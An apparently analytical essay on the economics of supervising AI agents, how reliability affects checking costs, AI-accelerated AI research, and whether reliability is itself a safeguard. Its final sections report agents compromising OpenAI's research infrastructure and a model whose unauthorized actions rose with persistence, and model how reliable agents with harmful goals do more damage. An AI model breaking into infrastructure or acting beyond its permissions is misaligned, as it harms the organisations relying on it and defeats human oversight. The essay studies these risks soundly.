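If automated tests flag the mistakes and each takes her five minutes to fix, she has 200 corrections a day at 99% accuracy, which would take nearly 17 hours. At 99.9% she has 20, which take 100 minutes, and at 99.99% she has two. In an eight-hour day, she can keep up with nine agents at 99% accuracy and 96 at 99.9%. Each improvement now lets her handle about ten times as many agents, although it barely helped when she read every step.

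The agents move from one action to the next without her, but she sets their goals, fixes their mistakes and answers for the results. Whether they are helping her depends largely on when she checks their work. If each agent proposes a change to a program and nothing goes live until she approves it, her position is much like that of someone reading twenty long drafts. If the agents send emails and pay invoices as they go, she learns about mistakes only afterwards. Anthropic describes an arrangement at the vehicle company Nuro that falls between helping and working alone. Research agents work through the night and return finished code, which engineers review in the morning.

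Few people supervise agents on this scale yet. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. Antoine Buteau's *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, a summary of their paper, reports that about two thirds of outside users ran no agents in parallel in the week studied, while 28.6% of OpenAI staff ran five or more. At the 99th percentile, staff accumulated 71 hours of agent work in a day, which Daniel Vaughan (2026) equates to about three agents running around the clock.

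OpenAI's staff have no limits on their use and know the product unusually well. The Next Web adds that no independent party has verified the figures and that the paper contains no data on whether the work improved. The figures count the agents people start, and a person can start more agents than she can supervise.

Reviewing finished work also takes time. If a reviewer spends 24 minutes on each proposal, twenty proposals fill an eight-hour day. Adding more agents would then not increase output unless the reviewer can check a larger piece of work in the same time.

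### Checking only the end

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, built an economic model around that possibility. A firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps, and a person or an AI system can do each one. The firm may let the AI do several consecutive steps as a "chain" and have a person verify only the last. If the verification fails, the AI repeats the whole chain until it succeeds. The expected human time for a chain is

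time to verify the last step / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

where each *q* is the AI's chance of getting that step right. The model assumes that steps fail independently, that verification takes no longer for a long chain than for its last step alone, and that running the AI costs nothing extra.

Under these assumptions, a firm may give the AI a step that a person does better. In one of their examples, the AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time. Taken alone, that step would take less human time by hand, but breaking the chain there would add human work and another check. Assigning each step separately to the person or the AI, whichever needs less human time, takes 35.4 units in total. Having the AI do all three steps in a chain takes 15.6, even though the chain needs about four attempts on average.

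Their formula can also be used to compare checking only the final result with reading every step. If every step has the same accuracy, *p*, and a check takes *c* minutes, the human time per completed step in a chain of *n* steps is *c*/(*n* × *p*ⁿ). This time is lowest when *n* is about 1/(1 − *p*). The next table assumes a five-minute check and uses the earlier figures for reading every step.

| Per-step accuracy | Human time per 1,000 steps, reading everything | Human time per 1,000 steps, checking the end of each chain | Best chain length |
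|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 750 minutes | 1,434 minutes | about 10 steps |
| 99% | 300 minutes | 137 minutes | about 100 steps |
| 99.9% | 255 minutes | 14 minutes | about 1,000 steps |
| 99.99% | 250 minutes | 1.4 minutes | about 10,000 steps |

The person should switch from reading everything to checking the end at about 97% accuracy. Just below that point, an improvement saves her a little correction time, while above it each tenfold improvement cuts her work to a tenth. Demirer and colleagues find similarly uneven gains in their model, where better AI may help only a little until it makes reorganizing the work worthwhile.

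Someone who uses chains of AI steps still checks the AI's work, but she benefits from further gains in accuracy as much as someone who runs an agent unattended, because she can leave the AI alone for longer between checks. When a system is reliable enough, better assistance can therefore mean longer autonomous runs.

The result depends heavily on how long a check takes. If the reviewer needs three extra seconds for each step in the chain, her time can't fall below 50 minutes per 1,000 steps, and later gains shrink again. Demirer and colleagues note that chaining would still be worthwhile as long as the added time is less than handling the step separately would take. Their other assumptions also favor the AI. In the model, a failed attempt does no damage and a retry always has a fresh chance of success, whereas real agents fail some tasks every time.

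Demirer and colleagues combined records of how people use Claude with data on the order of steps in business processes. The steps that AI carries out tend to come in consecutive runs. Similar steps in different workflows are also more likely to go to AI where the neighbouring steps do, which is partial evidence that the runs don't occur only because neighbouring steps are alike. The model predicts both patterns, but the records don't show whether anyone skipped the checks between steps.

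### The work that people keep

The economic model in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives more reason to expect people to stay involved. In the model, the quality of a product is the quality of its tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task can spoil the whole product, just as the failure of an O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks, and when a machine takes over one at a given quality, she can spend more time on the rest.

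Suppose a project has five tasks and is worth $1,000 if all of them are perfect. Machines do four and a person does the fifth. If each machine task has a quality of 90%, raising the quality of the person's task from 90% to 95% adds $33 to the project's value. If the machines reach 99%, the same improvement adds $48. Better AI makes the person's improvement more valuable, but most of that increase has happened by the time the machines reach 99%. At 99.9%, the improvement adds only $50.

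Gans and Goldfarb predict that partial automation can raise workers' income. They also predict that firms may automate several tasks at once even when machines improve gradually, because automating one task changes how much they gain from automating the others. A worker's advantage on the last task may grow as machines take over the others. If she has ten hours for five tasks, she can spend two on each, but once machines do four, she can spend all ten on the fifth. A machine then has to match that more careful work to replace her.

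The two models lead to different expectations because they treat mistakes differently. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a failed attempt only requires another check, so AI can take over a step even if people do it better. In Gans and Goldfarb's, poor work on one task lowers the value of all the others, so a careful person is worth keeping.

People use Claude Code partly as a helper and partly as an agent that works alone. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, so the agent was working through short chains of steps.

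People who knew more about the task got more unattended work from each instruction. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction in sessions with experts and 5 in sessions with novices. For comparable work, tests or other hard evidence confirmed success in about 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate or greater expertise. How long an agent usefully works alone therefore seems to depend on the person instructing it as well as on its accuracy. However, Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so some of the link may come from how it rated them.

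## Does reliability work speed up AI development in general?

Reliability work probably speeds up AI development, because developers use their own models to build the next ones and because dependable products bring in money for computing power. The size of the effect is unclear. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models were improving about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, mostly with help from AI that assisted researchers rather than working alone. People who want trustworthy assistants probably add little to this speedup, since developers have their own strong reasons to make agents reliable.

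### Two routes to faster progress

More reliable agents could speed up AI research by doing some of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes that research as a series of steps: designing an improvement, writing tests for it, building software to try it at scale, catching the bugs, and merging what works into a large training run. Capabilities advance "when all the steps go right together", and a failure at any step can hold up the rest. AI research is therefore a long task that compounding errors can ruin.

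The other route is through revenue. Companies pay more for reliable agents, and developers can spend the money on chips for experiments and training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model both routes as feedback loops in which improvements in AI lead to further improvements.

The two routes, faster research and more revenue, require different abilities. An agent that only tunes training software could speed up research without being much use to an insurance company, while revenue depends on agents or chatbots that many kinds of customers will pay for.

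### How much research do agents do?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

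The agents also often had human help when they succeeded. Over the preceding six months, more than half of their successes on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some of these interventions may have supplied information or changed the goal, so the figure doesn't measure how often the agents made mistakes. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

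OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, read the company's data as showing that the 80% horizon on real research tasks had stayed flat. In his later essay, with data to October, he found slow growth. Success rates can rise while the 80% horizon stays nearly flat, because agents can complete many more day-long tasks, as OpenAI's did between March and October, without getting much better at the short tasks they already complete four times in five. Completing more long tasks helps a researcher who starts many agents and discards the failures, but someone who wants to stop checking the work needs the 80% horizon to grow.

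In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

All of these figures come from companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. But the companies' interpretation of that evidence isn't always convincing. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research, and concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support it.

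### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR then examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October. It had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

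METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI advances research mainly by assisting researchers, more than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. This complicates the seventh claim, that autonomy speeds up AI development. Researchers who direct AI's work can evidently speed up development a good deal already. A more reliable assistant could therefore accelerate AI development even if nobody let agents run for longer.

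The result has several weaknesses. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" ones. The pace between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but finds it hard to say by how much.

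Estimates of how much AI speeds up research rose through the autumn. In August, Anthropic didn't yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the company's September estimate at 1.5 times or more, and the documentation for a later model gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher, partly because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. These estimates don't all measure the same thing, so the rise is only a rough indication that the effect is growing.

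### Why twelve times the productivity doesn't give twelve times the progress

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company.

One reason is that some of the work doesn't get faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get.

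Suppose a researcher spends 60% of her week writing code, 20% reviewing it and 20% deciding what to try. If AI lets her write code eight times as fast, the same work takes 0.6/8 + 0.4, or 47.5% of a week, so she is 2.1 times as fast overall. Even if writing code took no time, she would be only 2.5 times as fast. But if she wrote code eight times as fast and the AI's code were also reliable enough to halve her review time, she would be 2.7 times as fast. The factor of eight comes from Anthropic, which says its engineers' code output has grown by that much, although The Decoder notes that the real gain in productivity is unclear.

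In this example, reliability speeds up research by reducing the review that remains. None of the published figures separates this effect from that of models learning to do new things, so it is unclear how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from fewer mistakes.

### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

A doubling of the pace could be a one-time gain. Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in other inputs, such as researchers or training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1.

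- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both roughly tripled each year.
- The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency.
- The effect of capability on research effort is the proportional increase in effort for each extra index point. Almost no direct evidence exists for it.

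The product exceeds 1 only if each index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the increase at 9% per point, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087).

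Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. The loop would then have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam's estimate is 5 to 10 times, so much of their disagreement may depend on how far one trusts engineers' self-reports.

The newer polls suggest the opposite. Anthropic's staff reported twice the gain with its latest internal model that they had with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had doubled, each index point would have cleared the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about five points higher. The polls are too weak to establish that, but they show that it would take little to change the answer. In a July note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says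 an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

A self-sustaining loop does not necessarily lead to runaway growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards infinity is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time per cycle would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Agents that needed less correction would shorten each cycle, but training runs and experiments would still take time.

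Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, as in making existing software run faster. Those gains can be limited, because if two processes use equal amounts of computing power and AI nearly eliminates what one of them uses, the total falls only by half. Easy verification also makes reliability matter less to research, since tests and retries can make up for many unreliable steps. AI may therefore speed up research most where accurate steps matter least. Choices about what to study are harder to check, and a wrong one could waste weeks, but people still make most of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes research assistance, which AI has demonstrated, from a reliable and highly autonomous process of improvement, which remains uncertain.

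### Does revenue from reliable products buy faster progress?

Cunningham and colleagues think the revenue route already operates within single companies, because a company earns more as its AI improves and can then afford more chips. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold each year. But investors fund most of these companies' spending, so a developer's budget depends more on investors' expectations than on past revenue. Investors may fund reliable agents years before they exist, or withdraw if the agents disappoint.

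The estimate of 6.5 points per unit of log efficiency comes from data on training compute, so it can also indicate the gain from spending more on that compute. Doubling training compute would add about 4.5 points. If more reliable products let a developer use 10% more, the gain would be about 0.6 points, a little over half the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The developer could also spend the money on experiments, which used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

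Since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the revenue route can't explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but it may have kept progress from slowing. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010, and sustaining that growth takes money. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Money can't always buy more computing power, though. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

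Chat users can speed up autonomous AI this way even if none of the reliability they ask for carries over to agents, because their subscriptions help pay for the next model, whatever its purpose. How much they contribute is unknown. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd attributed the faster revenue growth he saw in early 2026 to Anthropic and expected it to slow towards the industry's rate. Neither he nor Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much of the revenue came from better reliability.

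### What "enabler" can mean

Someone who calls the users of AI assistants "enablers" of autonomous agents could be making any of three claims:

- Share of benefit: most of the value of a reliability gain goes to autonomous use.
- Causal contribution: the gain would have come later, or been smaller, without these users.
- Intention: the users want autonomous agents, or know that they are helping to bring them about.

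The previous section gave some support for the argument about who gains from the later "nines", but that argument concerns only how the benefit is shared. It doesn't follow that assistant users caused the gain.

| Who | Share going to autonomous use | Causal contribution | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat user who complains about false answers | Possibly large | Probably small | Better answers |
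| A company that buys agents | Large | Probably larger | Unattended work |
| A foundation that funds research on hallucination | Possibly large | Large only if developers would not have done the work | Often safer assistants |

Suppose agents' horizons double every four months, growing eightfold in a year, and that demand from assistant users speeds this up by a tenth. Horizons would then grow almost tenfold in a year and reach the eightfold mark about a month sooner. Even if 90% of the benefit went to autonomous use, demand from assistant users would still have brought that mark forward by about a month.

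A tenth may be too high. According to a social media post by Tanay Jaipuria, reproduced in the introduction to Naam's essay, Noam Brown of OpenAI said on a podcast that the company's top priority by a wide margin is AI that can do AI research, ahead of models that sell. This account is second-hand, but it agrees with OpenAI's stated aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company with that aim needs reliable agents even if chat users don't complain.

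In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. According to the company's data, the computing power allocated to one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59.2% over the following week, but increases for other models made up for about 85% of the drop. If staff and chips generally move between projects this easily, weaker demand for truthful chatbots would mostly redirect research rather than reduce it. For the same reason, a foundation that pays for hallucination research may free a developer's own staff to work on something else.

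Assistant users probably have the most influence on qualities that agent buyers don't already pay for, such as a chatbot's readiness to admit that it doesn't know. These qualities do the least to lengthen unsupervised runs, since an agent that stops to ask has a shorter run. Correct tool calls lengthen runs a great deal, but developers would work on them anyway. Assistant users therefore tend to have the most influence where agents benefit least, which weakens the case for blaming them for faster AI development.

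### The earlier dispute over human feedback

AI safety researchers had a similar dispute about reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI as an early step towards AI that does what people want, and it was later used to train ChatGPT. Critics complained that by making language models more useful and profitable, safety researchers had hastened the arrival of the dangerous systems they feared.

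Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mattered little to companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He thought RLHF would matter more later, but that somebody would have developed it by then anyway. He expected safety research to account for only a small part of overall AI progress, since few people did it and they weren't trying to speed up AI. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change. He didn't claim that all work on RLHF was good, and he warned against treating progress on it as progress on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend).

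Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed that imitation was a good substitute for RLHF. He thought RLHF was far more flexible, and doubted that developers could have collected good enough examples to stop a chatbot from saying offensive things, a problem that had caused earlier chatbots to fail. Christiano replied that the models trained with RLHF were only modestly better than those trained by imitation. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was built for conversation and easy for anyone to try.

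Neither of them doubted that ChatGPT had sped things up. They disagreed about how good the next best method was and how soon someone would have used it, and nobody could observe what would have happened without RLHF. For reliability, the substitute is easier to identify, because agent buyers and the developers' own researchers want much the same thing as chat users. Christiano's argument that others would have done the work is therefore stronger here than it was for RLHF in 2017, when few companies had a reason to develop it. His point about imitation doesn't apply as well, because there is no easy replacement for reliability when an agent fails on a tenth of its tasks and nobody can check its work.

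### Would reliability pass the Safetywashing test?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues proposed a way to tell whether a safety benchmark captures anything beyond general capability. They collected many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the single score that best summarizes them. Then they calculated how closely each safety benchmark tracked that score across models. If the two rise together, a developer can present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

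Scores on many safety benchmarks, including one that measures truthfulness, correlated closely with capability, but scores on others didn't. The choice of measure could matter as much as the quality being measured. The Brier score, which rewards a model both for being right and for accurately estimating its chance of being right, correlated with capability, but a measure of calibration error alone did not.

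Per-step accuracy would almost certainly fail the test, since accuracy on short tasks is much of what capability benchmarks measure. Princeton's scores suggest mixed results for the other measures. Overall reliability and calibration tracked accuracy closely, but consistency and the ability to tell successes from failures did not. A proper test would use a general capability score instead of accuracy on one benchmark, and would include many more models.

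A high correlation between reliability and general capability scores would mean that better reliability scores are poor evidence of differential progress, and that larger models may bring such gains without any special effort. It would not show that reliability research makes models more capable, because larger models could improve both scores even if the research had no effect on capability. Finding out whether it has an effect requires an experiment, such as training two otherwise identical models, one with a reliability method and one without, and comparing their general capabilities.

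A quality that correlates weakly with general capabilities can still increase autonomy. In the study of hospital records, the ability to signal doubtful answers had almost no connection with accuracy, so it would pass the Safetywashing test. But it also lets a hospital remove people from more of the work. Funding research on this ability might do little to speed up AI development and nothing to slow it, yet still extend unsupervised use.

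### Is reliability a safeguard in itself?

Reliability also prevents harm, since a more reliable agent would be less likely to delete a customer's database or book the wrong flight. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety, such as alignment or defences against dangerous agents. But if agents improve fastest on work that a program can grade, they may speed up capability research more than safety research, where it is often unclear what a correct answer would look like. OpenAI warns that nobody can assume safety will keep pace.

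Unreliability is also a poor safeguard, because errors disrupt useful and harmful plans alike. An agent that is 99% accurate per step has only a 0.66% chance of completing a harmful plan of 500 steps. But if someone runs it a thousand times without being stopped, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99%. Any protection errors give disappears as models improve. Restricting what agents can access is a better way to prevent harm, because it doesn't depend on their mistakes.

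Against this, a dependable agent does more harm than an unreliable one if it pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a fraction *w* of an agent's runs pursue a harmful goal, and that such a run causes damage *h* if it succeeds. The rest pursue the right goal and cause damage *a* if they fail. If the agent completes its runs with probability *S*, the average damage per run is

(1 − *w*) × (1 − *S*) × *a* + *w* × *S* × *h*

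Greater reliability reduces the expected cost of a run only when *w*/(1 − *w*) is smaller than *a*/*h*, where *w* is the share of runs with a harmful goal, *a* is the cost of an ordinary failure, and *h* is the cost of a completed harmful plan. If an ordinary failure costs $500 and a completed harmful plan costs $1 million, greater reliability reduces the expected cost only if fewer than about one run in 2,000 has a harmful goal. The table applies the formula to runs of 500 steps.

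| Per-step accuracy | Average damage, 1 run in 10,000 has a harmful goal | Average damage, 1 run in 100 has a harmful goal |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $500 | $560 |
| 99.9% | $260 | $6,260 |
| 99.99% | $120 | $9,540 |

The same improvement makes the first agent about four times safer and the second about 17 times more dangerous. The calculation leaves out the value of the work the agent completes and the damage a harmful plan can do before it fails. It also treats *w* as fixed, although training can change it. In GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, persistence and unauthorized actions rose together.

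Actual values of *w* are hard to find. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the system it used for training. An intrusion like that takes a series of successful steps, and less capable agents might have failed at one of them. A benchmark that measured only whether each step succeeded would have scored the agents that broke in as reliable.
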